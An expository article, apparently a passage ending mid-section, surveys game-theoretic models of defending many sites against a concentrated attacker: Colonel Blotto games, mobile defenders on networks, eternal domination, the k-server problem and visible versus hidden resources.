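# Mobile reserves and fast reallocation as a defence against concentrated attack

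## Why attackers concentrate and what a reserve changes

A reserve is a force that a defender assigns to no particular place in advance and keeps ready to send wherever it is needed. Armies hold reserves behind a front, fire services keep engines at central stations, and electricity grids keep spare generating capacity. A static defence instead assigns forces to particular sites before any attack and leaves them there. A site is any one place, system or stretch of front that the defender must hold. Whether a reserve or a static defence works better depends a good deal on the opponent. An intelligent attacker, unlike a fire or a storm, looks for the weakest site and can mass its whole force there, which is called concentration, while the defender's forces are spread over many sites. The problem is old in military thought and has a newer form in computing, where defenders may be able to shift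 processing power between tasks very quickly and the attacker may be an AI system.

### The Colonel Blotto game

The standard mathematical model is the Colonel Blotto game. Émile Borel published the first version in 1921, and Gross and Wagner named the colonel in *A Continuous Colonel Blotto Game* (1950), a RAND memorandum for the US Air Force. Blotto and his enemy have forces of different sizes, which they divide among several hills at the same time, each without knowing the other's choice. Whoever sends more to a hill wins it and collects its value. The model leaves out terrain and skill, and it covers only one round of fighting.

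A fixed plan does badly in this game. With three equally valuable hills and two armies of strength 1, if Blotto always sends a third of his army to each hill, an enemy who learns this can send half to each of two hills and win both. Every other fixed division can be beaten in a similar way, so good play is random, and Gross and Wagner worked out how to randomize. In this example, the amount sent to each hill should be equally likely to take any value from zero to two-thirds of the army. One of their methods for generating such divisions picks a random point on a hemisphere and projects it onto a triangle. Against this strategy, the enemy gets the same return from each soldier on any hill, up to two-thirds of his army, so no hill is a weaker target than the others.

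Colonel Blotto can afford to lose a hill. Many defenders cannot: one breached server may open a whole network. Paarporn and Marden (2026), in *Move Over, Prisoner's Dilemma*, a survey of Blotto games, give the result for a defender who must hold every site against an attacker who needs only one. Call the defender's strength X, the attacker's strength Y and the number of sites n. The defender's chance of holding everything is

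X / (2nY) if X is less than nY, and 1 − nY / (2X) otherwise.

These are the figures for the ordinary game against an enemy n times as strong, so the defender must add strength in proportion to the number of sites to keep the same chance of success. The attacker's best play is to send its whole force to one site chosen at random, because force sent to a second site does nothing to win the first. The defender's best play is to draw one amount of force at random and assign that amount to every site.

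Even that chance depends on secrecy. If any site has less than Y on it, an attacker who can see the placement goes there and wins. *Defending Critical Infrastructure* (Brown, Carlyle and colleagues, 2006) uses a city's subway as an example. The authorities have fewer guard teams than stations, a guarded station is invulnerable, and the attackers see where the guards are before choosing a target. The best the city can do is guard its most valuable stations and accept attacks on the rest. To justify assuming a well-informed attacker, Brown and colleagues cite a captured al Qaeda manual's claim that at least 80 percent of information about an enemy can be obtained from open sources. Real attackers will often know less, but this worst case is a sensible one to plan for where guards stand in public view.

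Powell (2009), in *Sequential, nonzero-sum "Blotto"*, studied the general case of the same order of play, in which the defender distributes its resources first and the attacker then picks a site. The defender does not need to randomize. Its one best distribution makes the attacker's most attractive target as unattractive as possible. This limits the damage, but the attacker can still choose where to strike.

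### Ten sites and one attacker

For example, an attacker of strength 1 threatens ten sites and will attack one of them with its full strength. A defending force of equal strength is enough to hold a site, and losing any site counts as defeat.

A static defence needs strength 10, one unit at each site, to be certain of holding all ten sites. Even slightly less fails if the attacker can see it. For example, 9.9 units spread evenly leave 0.99 at each site, and the attacker can take any of them. If the defender instead hides units at randomly chosen sites, one unit meets the attack one time in ten, and five units at separate sites meet it half the time.

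The single-body assumption matters because an attacker who can do harm with small detachments can send one to each of two sites, and a lone guard cannot be at both. Paarporn and Marden's formula allows the attacker to divide its force, and for ten sites and equal strengths it yields one chance in twenty. It also limits only each side's average strength, so either side can use more on one occasion if it uses less on others. Under that rule, the defender does best by leaving all ten sites bare nine times out of ten and covering all of them, with about ten units on average, the rest of the time. Few real defenders could save up strength in that way, so the one-in-ten figure is probably easier to reason with, provided the attack comes in one piece.

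Now suppose the defender keeps its one unit uncommitted, always sees where the attack falls, and always gets there in time. Strength 1 is then enough to hold all ten sites, a tenth of what the static defence needs. If the reserve can split, it is also enough against an attack divided among several sites, since the parts of the attack still add up to 1.

The reserve in this example needs no secrecy, because it responds in the same way to an attack on any site. The attacker gains nothing from knowing its size, position or orders. Brown and colleagues use a similar order of play in what they call defender-attacker-defender models. The defender first hardens some assets, the attacker strikes, and the defender then runs what is left of the system as well as it can, for instance by sending oil through the surviving pipelines. The attacker in these models predicts that last step perfectly and chooses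 its strike accordingly. Predicting the response helps the attacker only if the response to a strike on some target is poor.

### Who moves last

The tenfold saving depends on the reserve moving only after the attacker has committed to a site. If the reserve moves first, the attacker can threaten one site, see the reserve go there, and strike another before it can turn round. The one unit then protects nothing and does worse than the hidden guard, which met the attack one time in ten.

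*Dynamic Adversarial Resource Allocation* (Guan, Shishika and colleagues, 2023) proves a general form of this. In its game, the defender moves its forces, the attacker sees this and moves its own, and then the two sides compare strength at each site. The attacker starts with all its forces in one place. If the defender has less than the attacker's full strength at any site that matters within the attacker's next step, including the starting place if it is such a site, the attacker can win there. The defender therefore needs at least the attacker's strength multiplied by the number of these sites. When all ten sites lie within one step of each other, the defender needs ten times the attacker's strength, so the reserve saves nothing over the static defence. Where roads or network links limit the attacker's next step to two or three sites, the defender may keep part of the saving.

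Having enough force in total does not solve the problem either. *Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Game* (Shishika, Guan and colleagues, 2021), which presents the first version of this game, gives an example in which a defender has seven units for seven sites and faces an attacker of strength 1. Four of the units start stacked at a site too far from the threatened end of the map. The attacker advances to a point from which it can strike either of two empty sites, and only one defending unit can reach them in time. The attacker sees which site the defender sends that unit to and takes the other.

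Both papers rightly treat the attacker moving last as a worst case, but real opponents seldom take turns so neatly. If both sides had to choose at the same instant, the single unit would again have a one-in-ten chance of guessing right. In practice, who moves last depends on how long the attacker needs to break off and strike again, compared with how long the reserve needs to follow. A missile in flight or a landing force already ashore cannot easily go elsewhere, so the defender moves last. An attacker who can easily probe ten sites and decide late moves after the defender.

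### Response time and holding time

"In time" also needs a definition. The response time runs from the start of an attack until the reserve takes effect, and it covers detecting the attack, deciding what to do, moving, and deploying on arrival. The holding time is how long the site can resist before the damage is decisive or beyond repair. The basic condition for a reserve is that

response time ≤ holding time

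at whichever site the attacker picks. If it fails at one site out of ten, an informed attacker goes to that one.

Security engineers arrived at the same rule. The writer Winn Schwartau expresses it as P > D + R, meaning that protection must last longer than detection and reaction combined. In his example, a jewellery shop's alarm and police response together take 121 seconds. An ordinary window gives almost no protection, so robbers have about two minutes to work. The shop could ask for faster police or fit glass that lasts more than 121 seconds. Sandia National Laboratories, a US government laboratory, teaches designers of guarded facilities the same comparison, with the intruder's "task time" in place of Schwartau's protection.

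A reserve's usefulness depends on the slowest part of its response, which may not be travel. Farhang and Grossklags (2017), in *When to Invest in Security?*, describe the hijacking of an Ethiopian Airlines flight in February 2014. The co-pilot told ground control that he had taken the aircraft and was heading for Geneva, so detecting the hijacking took almost no effort. He landed at 6:02 a.m. The Swiss Air Force had fighters but sent no escort, because at the time it did not fly before 8 a.m. on weekdays.

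In computer break-ins the delay more often lies in detection. Farhang and Grossklags searched a public database of security incidents up to 2016 and found 150 malware and hacking cases with an exact discovery time, which averaged about 198 days. Only five cases recorded exactly how long the intruder took to steal data. Four of those had a discovery time precise enough to compare, and in all four the theft came before the discovery. In one case the theft took two days and discovery took fifteen, and in another the theft took two months and discovery took a year. These cases indicate how wide the gap can be when the condition fails, but they are weak evidence of how often it fails, because there are only four and a database of breaches leaves out attacks that defenders stopped early.

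Late detection also wastes whatever holding time a site has. A US military facilities manual, *UFC 4-021-02NF* (2006), adds up an intruder's delays: eight to ten seconds to climb a fence, a run across open ground, one to two minutes to break through an outer door, two to four for a hardened inner door, and three minutes of work inside. The total is 8 minutes 39 seconds. With a sensor on the fence, the guards have nearly all of that time to arrive. With the same walls and doors but only a motion detector in the innermost room, they have three minutes.

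### What a small garrison is for

The condition explains why a few troops on the spot can be worth far more than their fighting strength. If the reserve needs six hours to reach any of the ten sites and an empty site falls in two, the reserve is useless and the defender again needs strength 10. A garrison of 0.1 at each site would lose on its own, but if it can hold out for eight hours behind decent walls, the reserve arrives in time. The defence then needs 1 unit in garrisons and 1 in reserve, a fifth of the static total.

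A garrison changes the outcome only if it extends the holding time to six hours. Extending it from two hours to five would have taken the same resources and made no difference. Endurance beyond six hours only provides a margin in case the reserve starts late or meets a blocked road. Paarporn and Marden report that force placed in advance, where the opponent can see it, is worth less per unit than force placed later. However, their model does not include time, so it omits the delay that a garrison provides.

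Barriers as well as soldiers can delay an attack. Kane and Kodlick (1983) note in *Access Denial Systems* that guarded facilities get their delay from on-site guards, barriers, or both, and argue that better barriers may be cheaper than the guards.

### Reaction, concealment and sharing

People who recommend holding a reserve may have any of three benefits in mind, and each can exist without the others.

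Reaction is the benefit of choosing where to defend after the attack is visible. It let one unit stop every attack in the ten-site example, but it disappears when the response is too slow or the attacker can switch targets after the defender responds.

Concealment is the benefit of an opponent not knowing where force will appear. The lone guard hidden at random relies only on concealment. It never moves, but it still stops one attack in ten. Spies or good cameras are enough to remove that benefit. A reserve parked in plain sight has no concealment, but it may still defend well by reacting to attacks.

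Sharing is the benefit of covering many sites from one stock. Each of the ten sites could face an attack of strength 1, so ten commanders preparing separately for the worst would ask for ten units in total. The only attacker has one unit of force, so the ten worst cases cannot all happen on the same day, and a common stock can be sized to match that one unit. Fire services rely on the same reasoning, though they face no enemy. The benefit holds only while the total threat stays small. If a second attacker of strength 1 strikes another site at the same time, a reserve of 1 loses one of the two sites, however quickly it moves and however well it hides.

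## Moving defenders over a network

In the ten-site example, one unit of reserve was as effective as ten when it could always follow the attack, but it protected nothing when the attacker could always sidestep it. Most real defenders fall between those cases, because roads, corridors or cables limit where either side can go next. Shishika and colleagues, and then Guan and colleagues, worked out how to calculate the force a defender needs on a given map. Their model, the dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto game, adds movement to the static Colonel Blotto game.

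### The rules of the game

The map is a network of sites with links between them, and some links may run one way only. A force can stay put only if its site has a link to itself. The defender must hold certain key sites, which may be all of them. Play runs in this order:

1. The attacker places its forces. The defender sees them and places its own wherever it likes.
2. The attacker looks at the defender's placement and moves its forces, each part along one link.
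3. If the attacker now has more force than the defender at any key site, it wins. A tie is good enough for the defender.
4. Otherwise the defender looks at the attacker's new position and moves its own forces along one link, and play returns to step 2.

Neither side loses any force along the way. The defender succeeds by matching the attacker at every key site, turn after turn.

Guan and colleagues give an example with three sites. Two attacking robots start together at site 3, and the defender puts two robots at each site. The attacker sends one robot to site 2. The defender then moves a robot from site 3 to site 1, which leaves one at site 3. Both attackers then meet there and win two to one. The defender had six robots against two and would have been safe if it had not moved any.

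### Planning several moves ahead

A player's reachable set contains every distribution of forces it can produce with its next move. The defender's required set contains every distribution that would be safe against any next move by the attacker. In each of these distributions, the defender has at least as much force at each key site as the attacker could bring there in one move, which is the total of the attacker's forces on all sites with a link into that site. In the three-site example, the divided attackers could next put one robot on site 1, two on site 2, or two on site 3. The defender therefore needed at least 1, 2 and 2 robots at the three sites, and it chose 3, 2 and 1.

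Adding this up over all the key sites gives the minimum total strength described earlier. If an attacker of strength Y is massed at a site with d exits to key sites, the defenders need a total strength of at least dY. A link from the site to itself counts as an exit.

That minimum may not be enough, because a defender can be safe now but badly placed for the next turn. Shishika and colleagues give an example of a five-site network, with at most three exits per site, where three defending units face one attacking unit. While the attacker is at site 1, the three units can cover every site it threatens. The attacker then moves to site 2, where it threatens a different group of sites, and one defending unit is too far away to help cover them. The attacker wins on its next move, and it can do this against any defender with fewer than four units.

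To allow for such traps, Guan and colleagues define k-step safe sets and build them up one turn at a time. Write P(i) for the required set when the whole attacking force is at site i, and R(x) for the reachable set from the defender's distribution x. Then

Q₀(i) = P(i)

Qₖ(i) = all x in P(i) such that, for every site j the attacker can move to from i, R(x) overlaps Qₖ₋₁(j).

A distribution in Q₀(i) survives the attacker's next move. One in Q₁(i) survives that move and, wherever the attacker goes, lets the defender reach a distribution that survives the following move. Each further round of the calculation extends this guarantee by one turn. The sets can only shrink as k grows, and if they stop shrinking before they are empty, the remaining distributions are safe indefinitely. The paper reports that on connected networks with two-way links, the calculation always settled within as many rounds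 as there were sites, but it does not prove that this must happen.

The critical resource ratio is the smallest ratio of defending to attacking strength that guarantees a safe distribution wherever the attacker starts. Below that ratio, an attacker who plays well wins, and at or above it a defender who plays well never loses. The ratio can depend on how long the defence has to last. On one six-site network, holding out through the second time step requires 3.5 defending units per attacking unit, and holding out indefinitely requires 4.

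### Rings and fully linked networks

A ring in which every site links to itself and to the next one shows how many units a mobile defence can save. The attacker can only stay or move one step forward, so the defender keeps one unit at the attacker's site and one at the site ahead. Both defending units advance when the attacker does and otherwise stay put. Two units per attacking unit are therefore enough, and the defender cannot manage with fewer because each site has two exits.

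Shishika and colleagues proved this for rings of any length and for attackers who divide their forces, provided the defender's starting position lets it survive the first turn. On a ring of ten sites, a mobile defence needs 2 units and a static defence needs 10. On a ring of a thousand sites, the mobile defence still needs only 2. If both sides can also move backwards, the ratio rises to 3, with one unit at the attacker's site and one on each side of it.

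When every site is one move from every other, the ratio equals the number of sites, as it did for the ten sites earlier. Defenders in the ring do better, though they move no faster, because the attacker has only two places to go next, however large the ring is. A road or data link that both sides can use may therefore do a defender more harm than good, even if it shortens the reserve's journeys.

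### How single links change the ratio

Guan and colleagues found that adding links to a network can lower the ratio as well as raise it. They start with five sites in a one-way ring where no site links to itself, so every force has to move one step forward each turn. One defending unit can follow one attacking unit for ever, and the ratio is 1. Making a single link two-way raises it to 5. Making the neighbouring link two-way as well lowers it to 4. If they instead keep that second link one-way and let forces wait at one particular site, the ratio falls from 5 to 3.

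The jump from 1 to 5 occurs because the defender cannot wait. The two-way link lets the attacker go forward or turn back, and the defender has to cover both. If the attacker turns back, the unit that was guarding the way forward must keep moving and go most of the way round the ring before it can help again. The attacker can turn back again while that unit is still travelling. A site where forces can wait lets the defender keep a unit close by, so adding that one link reduces the number of units needed by two.

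Five units for five sites is no better than a static defence, and networks with one-way links can be worse. In the paper's trials, the ratio never exceeded the number of sites when all links were two-way, but sometimes did when some were one-way. The paper also describes a network in which a unit that guards a certain site must then move into a dead end and can never return, so no finite force can hold that network indefinitely. These maps are artificial, but the same problem can arise wherever a reserve cannot easily return after use.

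### Why dividing the force does not help the attacker

Guan and colleagues prove that an attacker in this game cannot do better by splitting up to pull the defence in several directions. If the attacker has any winning strategy, it also has one in which its whole force stays together.

The proof assigns part of the defending force to shadow each part of the attacking force. Suppose the defender is strong enough to hold when the attacker moves as a single body. If the attacker sends two-thirds of its force one way and a third the other way, the defender divides its own force in the same proportions. Each defending part then plays a separate game against the part it shadows. At any site, the attacker's strength is the sum of its parts there, and the defender's is at least the sum of what is needed to hold against each of them, so the site holds.

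The harder step comes when two attacking parts meet at one site and merge. Their shadows merge too, but they may have arrived from different directions and have different shapes. Scaled up to full size, the merged shadow is a weighted average of distributions that are each safe against an attacker at that site. The safe sets are convex, meaning that any weighted average of a set's members is also in the set, so the merged shadow is safe too. The same argument applies on every later turn.

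The theorem depends on several assumptions. Both sides can divide their forces into any fraction, and a third of a force has exactly a third of the effect. The defender sees all the attacking parts and directs all its own from one centre. The attacker needs only one site and gains nothing extra from taking two. If the forces are made up of whole robots, the proof still works when the ratio is a whole number, because the defender can assign a separate team of, say, four to each attacking robot. With a ratio of 3.5, seven robots might hold off two attackers that stay together, but they cannot form two equal teams if the attackers separate. An attacker may also strike many sites at once in the hope of overloading the defender's ability to see and direct, which the theorem assumes.

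Guan and colleagues also tried the strategies on the Robotarium, a test bed for small mobile robots at Georgia Tech. One map had seven sites, five of which the defender had to hold, and a calculated ratio of 4. Eight defending robots held off two attackers, but when the researchers removed one defender, the attackers broke through within a few turns, as calculated. In another run, four defenders kept pace with a single intruder in a building with six key rooms, though this was an easy test because the intruder chose its rooms at random.

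The robots show that machines can carry out the plan in whole units without colliding. They are not evidence about real fighting, because a central program chose the moves and the outcome at each site depended only on the number of robots.

### Defending with limited sight

A defender who cannot see the whole map needs more force. Chen, Ferguson and colleagues (2022), in *Path Defense in Dynamic Defender-Attacker Blotto Games (dDAB) with Limited Information*, calculated how much more for a defender who must hold every site on a shortest route between two points. The defender sees attackers only when they are on the route or within k links of it. For a route of L sites and an attacker of strength Y, it needs

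X = (3 × ⌊L / (2k + 3)⌋ + min(L mod (2k + 3), 3)) × Y,

where ⌊ ⌋ means rounding down and "mod" gives the remainder after division. For a route of 23 sites the formula gives these figures:

| Links of warning (k) | Defending units per attacking unit |
|---|---|
| 0 | 23 |
| 1 | 15 |
| 2 | 11 |
| 4 | 7 |
| 10 or more | 3 |

Each team has three defenders because a site off the route can touch at most three sites on it, and these must be next to each other, or there would be a shorter route. Three defenders side by side can therefore cover everything that an attacker next to the route can strike. Each team guards a section of 2k + 3 sites and waits in the middle. An attacker that comes into view k links away needs k moves to reach the route, which gives the team enough time to cover either end of its section. If the attacker disappears from view, the team returns to the middle, since the attacker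 may reappear anywhere.

With no warning, the defender has to occupy every site, as in a static defence. One link of warning cuts the requirement by about a third, and warning beyond ten links saves nothing more. Spending on sensors can therefore replace a good deal of spending on forces, at least at first. The figures assume the worst possible network around the route, so a defender who knows the actual network may need a smaller force. They also assume attackers move no faster than defenders, and Chen and colleagues leave faster attackers to future work.

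Two papers from 2025 study games with different rules. *Reinforcement Learning for Game-Theoretic Resource Allocation on Graphs* (An and Zhou, 2025) gives both sides equal forces and has them move at the same moment, and whoever controls more sites wins. Programs trained by trial and error regularly beat opponents that moved at random or greedily, and won about half their games against other trained programs. A player in that game can lose a site and still win, so the results do not give a critical resource ratio, but they suggest that good play is learnable when neither side has the advantage of moving last. The model in *HGFormer* (2025) adds losses. One side places its forces, the other sees them and responds, and then both shift forces along the links. The weaker side at any site loses everything it has there, so sending too small a reserve is worse than sending none.

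### Guards who answer one attack after another

Mathematicians have a separate line of work on mobile guards, which started from a story about the Roman Empire. *Protecting a Graph with Mobile Guards* (Klostermeyer and Mynhardt, 2014) recounts that in the fourth century the emperor Constantine had only four field armies to protect eight regions. Local troops were to disrupt an invasion until a field army came. An army could move to help a neighbouring region only if another army stayed behind. Constantine put two armies in Rome and two in Constantinople, which covered every region except Britain. Getting an army to Britain took at least four moves.

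In the mathematical version, called Roman domination, each site receives 0, 1 or 2 armies, and every site with none must be next to a site with two. *On the Strong Roman Domination Number of Graphs* (Álvarez-Ruiz, González Yero and colleagues, 2015) defines a network's Roman domination number as the smallest total number of armies that meets this condition. Constantine's four armies were enough to meet it, but his placement left Britain uncovered. A map in *Roman Census* (2022) puts two armies in Rome, which covers all its neighbours, and one in each of the two remaining regions. A reserve of the right size can therefore still leave a gap if it is stationed in the wrong places.

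Roman domination guarantees a defence only against the next attack. Once one of Rome's two armies has left, the other has to stay, and Rome's remaining neighbours may have no army free to defend them. Eternal domination requires a defence against an endless sequence of attacks. Guards stand on sites, at most one to each, and every empty site must have a guard next door. The attacker picks an empty site, a neighbouring guard moves there, and the new arrangement must again cover the whole network. The eternal domination number is the smallest number of guards that can defend the network for ever.

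On a ring of five sites with two-way links, two guards can respond to any single attack. For example, guards at sites 1 and 3 are next to all the remaining sites. If the attacker strikes site 2, whichever guard moves there leaves site 4 or site 5 with no guard next to it. The same problem arises from any other starting position, so a lasting defence needs three guards.

Klostermeyer and Mynhardt give a lower and an upper limit on the number of guards a network needs. It needs at least as many guards as there are sites in the largest group with no links between them, because an attacker can strike those sites one after another, and a guard who has answered one attack cannot step directly to the next site. It needs at most as many guards as the smallest number of groups into which the network can be divided so that all sites within a group link directly to each other. Each guard can then look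 after one group and never leave it.

Guards who share a whole network sometimes do better than guards who each keep to a district. A 2009 conjecture held that this could not happen if the fewest guards who can cover the network against a single attack can also defend it for ever. Adamczewski and Klostermeyer (2026), in *A Counterexample to an Eternal Domination Conjecture*, disproved it with a network of 243 sites found by OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra. Three guards can defend that network for ever, but dividing it into districts in which every site is linked to every other, with one guard each, takes at least five guards. A program checked all 1,987,821 ways of covering the network with three guards and found that, whichever site was attacked, one guard could move there and leave the three in another covering position. Dividing a reserve into permanent districts can therefore waste part of it, although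 this carefully chosen network is very different from a typical front line or computer network.

The rules so far let only one guard move after each attack. If all of them may move, two guards are enough for the ring of five. When the attacker strikes the site between them, one guard goes there and the other steps away from it to restore the cover. A lasting defence then never needs more than twice as many guards as covering the network once, according to *Eternal domination in Cayley graphs* (2026), and on some symmetrical networks, including rings, it needs no extra guards. The guards that do not answer an attack can therefore help by moving to fill the gaps left by the one that does. Calamoneri and Corò (2025) show in *m-Eternal Domination and Variants on Some Classes of Finite and Infinite Graphs* that finding the smallest sufficient number of guards is NP-hard, which means that no known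 method solves all large cases efficiently.

Eternal domination and the dynamic Blotto game can require very different numbers of defenders on the same map. If thirty sites all link to each other, eternal domination needs only one guard, because the guard sees where the attack is and can move there before it takes effect. The Blotto defender needs thirty units for each attacking unit, because the attacker moves last. If the thirty sites instead form a ring with two-way links and forces can stay at any site, the Blotto defender needs three units, which follow the attacker around. Eternal domination needs ten guards on this ring, even if they can all move, because an attack can appear at any site without having to travel there.

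Which model fits a defender depends on how attacks arrive. An army marching along roads is closer to the Blotto attacker, while a missile or an intruder who can reach any exposed server is closer to the attacker in eternal domination. In the second case, good links between sites clearly help the defender, provided the attacked site can hold until help comes.

### What it costs to keep answering

A reserve can reach every attack in time and still wear itself out by travelling. The k-server problem models this travel. A defender has k mobile servers at points with known distances between them. Requests arrive one at a time, and the defender must send a server to each one immediately, knowing nothing about later requests. The aim is to keep the total distance travelled low.

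The benchmark is the shortest total distance the servers could have travelled to meet every request if the defender had known all the requests in advance. A rule for moving the servers has a competitive ratio of c if servers following it never travel more than c times the benchmark, plus a fixed amount that depends on their starting positions.

Always sending the nearest server can work very badly. Suppose one server is at A, another is at C, 100 kilometres away, and requests alternate between A and a point B one kilometre from A. The server at A shuttles between A and B forever, while the one at C never moves. In hindsight, a single journey from C to B would have put one server at each point and ended all movement.

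Manasse, McGeoch and Sleator introduced the problem in 1988. They showed that no deterministic rule can guarantee a ratio below k if there are more than k points, and conjectured that a ratio of k is always possible. *The k-server conjecture is true* (Coester, Koutsoupias and Zbysiński, 2026) proves this conjecture. GPT-6 Astra derived a proof for any number of servers by building on the authors' work on three servers, then adapted it to a more natural algebraic form that the authors supplied.

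The work function algorithm achieves this ratio. After each request, it calculates, for every possible arrangement of the servers, the shortest distance that would have met all requests so far and ended in that arrangement, and adds the distance to get there from the present one. The servers then move to the arrangement with the lowest sum that also meets the current request. In the example, the short trips between A and B gradually raise the sum for leaving a server at C, until bringing it over gives a lower sum. Coester and colleagues prove that under this algorithm the servers travel at most k times the minimum distance, plus the sum of the distances between their starting points. The previous best guarantee for the algorithm on all networks was 2k − 1 times the minimum.

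An opponent who can predict the movements of a ten-unit reserve may be able to make it travel about ten times as far as it would with perfect foresight. False alarms and small raids can have this effect even if they all fail. Adding units raises the guaranteed ratio but not necessarily the distance travelled, because a larger reserve also has a lower minimum distance to cover. The model leaves out time limits, so it can indicate how tired a reserve may become but not whether it will arrive late.

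Unpredictable movement lowers the ratio if the attacker must fix its sequence of strikes in advance, without watching the servers. When all points are equally far apart, a randomized rule can reduce the ratio from k to a value that grows only as fast as the logarithm of k. Bubeck, Coester and Rabani showed in 2023 that on some networks the ratio must grow at least as fast as the square of the logarithm, so the logarithmic result does not extend to every network, as researchers had hoped it would. The square of the logarithm is still far below k when k is large, so a large reserve can gain a good deal from hiding its movements as well as its position.

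## Committing resources early or late

The guards and servers described so far could all move, but most defenders fix a good part of their resources in place before any attack, because walls and locks cannot be moved and a fixed defence often costs less than a mobile one. How much they lose by doing this depends on what the attacker can see and how much they can still decide once the attack has begun.

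### Committing everything first

In Powell's sequential game, the defender places all its resources before the attacker moves, so it has no reserve. It places them to make the attacker's best target as unattractive as possible, judging the sites by the attacker's values even if its own differ.

Suppose three sites are worth 10, 6 and 3 to the attacker. The defender has 80 points of protection, and each point cuts the chance of a successful attack on its site by one percentage point. The best division puts 55 points on the first site, 25 on the second and none on the third. An attack on either of the first two is then worth 4.5 to the attacker on average, and an attack on the third is worth 3.

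The attacker is indifferent between the first two sites, but the defender may not be. If the defender would lose 20 with the first site and 5 with the second, its expected loss is 9 from an attack on the first and 3.75 from an attack on the second. Powell shows that in equilibrium the attacker strikes whichever of its equally good targets gives the defender the smaller expected loss. If the attacker were going to strike the first site, the defender could move a little protection there from the second, making the second the better target for the attacker.

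Once the attacker has chosen the second site, 55 of the defender's 80 points are protecting a site that nobody is attacking. If the defender could move all 80 to the second site in time, the attack would succeed one time in five instead of three times in four.

### Visible and hidden resources

Paarporn, Chandan and colleagues (2023), in *Reinforcement Strategies in General Lotto Games*, let the defender commit part of its strength early and part late. The General Lotto game is the variant of Colonel Blotto in which budgets have to hold only on average. Their version has two stages:

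1. The defender spreads its pre-allocated resources, P in total, over the sites. The attacker sees where they are, and the defender cannot change them afterwards.
2. Both sides place their real-time resources at the same moment, without seeing each other's choice. The defender has R of these on average and the attacker has Y.

The defender's pre-allocated and real-time resources add up at each site, and the side with the larger total wins the site's value. The paper compares pre-allocated resources to antivirus software, whose abilities an attacker can learn in advance, and real-time resources to intrusion detectors that the defender keeps moving.

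The best way to place the pre-allocated resources is in proportion to the sites' values. The share of the total value that the defender can then expect to keep depends on how strong it is. Write S for √(R(R + 2P)). If P is at least Y, or if R is at least 2(Y − P)² / (2Y − P), the share is

1 − (Y / 2R) × ((R + S) / (P + R + S))².

If the defender has some real-time resources but falls short of both conditions, the share is

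R / (2(Y − P)).

In this second case, pre-allocated resources have the same effect as reducing the attacker's budget by P. A defender with no real-time resources keeps 1 − Y/P if P is larger than Y. Otherwise, the defender keeps nothing, because the attacker can send slightly more than the visible amount to every site.

To compare the two kinds of resources, Paarporn and colleagues ask how many pre-allocated units would do as well on their own as a given number of real-time units. The number of pre-allocated units needed per real-time unit is the effectiveness ratio. It is 2 when R is at least Y, and

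2Y² / (R(2Y − R))

when R is smaller. Take an attacker with Y = 1. A defender with one real-time unit keeps half the value, and would need two pre-allocated units to do the same. A defender with half a real-time unit keeps a quarter of the value, and would need 1⅓ pre-allocated units, which is a ratio of about 2.7. With a tenth of a unit the ratio is about 10.5. It grows without limit as the defender gets weaker, since visible resources on their own achieve nothing until they exceed the attacker's whole budget.

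A single site shows where the factor of two comes from. If the attacker can see two defending units there, it has to send slightly more than two to win. An attacker that has one unit on average can do this about half the time. Suppose instead that the defender sends a hidden amount, equally likely to be anything from zero to two, so that it uses one unit on average. An attacker that sends two units is certain to win, and one that sends one unit wins half the time, so each win takes two units on average, about the same as against two visible units.

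Visible resources are much more effective when combined with hidden ones. Against an attacker with one unit, a defender keeps nothing with one pre-allocated (visible) unit and 50 percent with one real-time (hidden) unit. With half a unit of each, the formula gives 46 percent, so the defender loses only 4 percentage points by making half its strength visible, provided the other half stays hidden.

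### When early commitment is cheap enough

A visible unit may still be the better purchase if it costs less. Paarporn and colleagues give the defender a budget M, with real-time units costing 1 each and pre-allocated units costing c. The defender should buy pre-allocated units only if c is below 1 and also below M/Y. It should then spend this fraction of its budget on them:

2(1 − c) / (2 − c).

In the paper's example, the attacker has one unit, the defender's budget is 1.333, and c is 0.423. The defender's best mix is 2.309 pre-allocated units and 0.357 real-time units, which keeps 75 percent of the value. Buying only real-time units would keep 62.5 percent, and buying only pre-allocated units about 68 percent. Nearly three-quarters of the money goes on pre-allocated units, which are visible, but every best mix in the paper includes some hidden, real-time units.

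Defenders with smaller budgets need a bigger discount on pre-allocated units, relative to real-time ones, to justify buying them. With a budget of 0.5 against an attacker with one unit, the defender should buy no pre-allocated units while they cost more than half as much as real-time ones. Once the price drops below half, it should spend two-thirds of its budget on them. A small error in estimating costs could therefore lead to a very different defence, although near the threshold the two choices give almost the same result.

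Early commitment may no longer be worthwhile if the attacker can respond with a commitment of its own. Paarporn and colleagues could solve this version only for a single site. In their example, the defender has a budget of 0.5 and pays 0.2 for each pre-allocated unit, so it can buy at most 2.5 units. The attacker pays 0.5 for each of its own. If the attacker's budget is slightly below 1.25, the defender can commit more than the attacker can match, and it holds the site about half the time. If the attacker's budget is slightly above 1.25, the attacker can outbid any early commitment, so the defender should make none, and its chance of holding the site drops to about 15 percent. Before committing early, a defender should therefore know whether the attacker will have time to respond.

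The advantage of real-time resources in all these games comes from concealment and the freedom to choose where to put them. The defender never reacts to an attack, because both sides place their last resources at the same moment. The ratio of two therefore measures the value of concealment, not the value of a reserve held back until the defender sees where the attack falls.

### Sharing between defenders before an attack

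Moving resources early can help defenders even when the attacker sees the move. *A Three-Stage Colonel Blotto Game with Applications to Cyber-Physical Security* (Gupta, Schwartz and colleagues, 2014) studies two defenders, such as the operators of two computer networks, who face the same attacker. The defenders can first pay to add sites, and can then transfer resources to each other, but only if neither ends up worse off. The attacker sees these choices, divides its force between the two defenders, and fights a separate Blotto game against each.

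Under the paper's payoff formulas, a defender can gain by giving resources away for nothing in return. Suppose two equally valuable networks have ten servers each. Their defenders have 2 units and 0.5 units of resources, and the attacker has 2. The attacker does best to send one unit against each network. The stronger defender then expects to keep 75 percent of its network, and the weaker one 25 percent.

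If the stronger defender gives 0.25 units to the weaker, the attacker has to send more against the weaker network to keep getting good results there, and its best division becomes about 0.85 and 1.15. The stronger defender then keeps 75.6 percent and the weaker 33 percent. The gift draws part of the attack away from the stronger defender, which makes up for the resources it gave away.

For other budgets and costs, Gupta and colleagues find that the best choice is to transfer nothing and add no sites. In every case the attacker moves after the transfer and knows about it, so this kind of reallocation can influence the attacker's choice but cannot be made in response to it.

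### Interceptors assigned after launch

Missile defence is a clear case of reacting to an actual attack, because the attacker has already committed the warheads in flight. Chow's *Survey of Investigations into the Missile Allocation Problem* (1985) traces the mathematics through a 1972 monograph by Ross Eckler and Stefan Burr, the first comprehensive survey of the subject. Researchers distinguish local interceptors, which can protect only one target, from area interceptors, which can protect any target in a region. They also distinguish defences by whether the defender sets aside a number of interceptors for each target beforehand.

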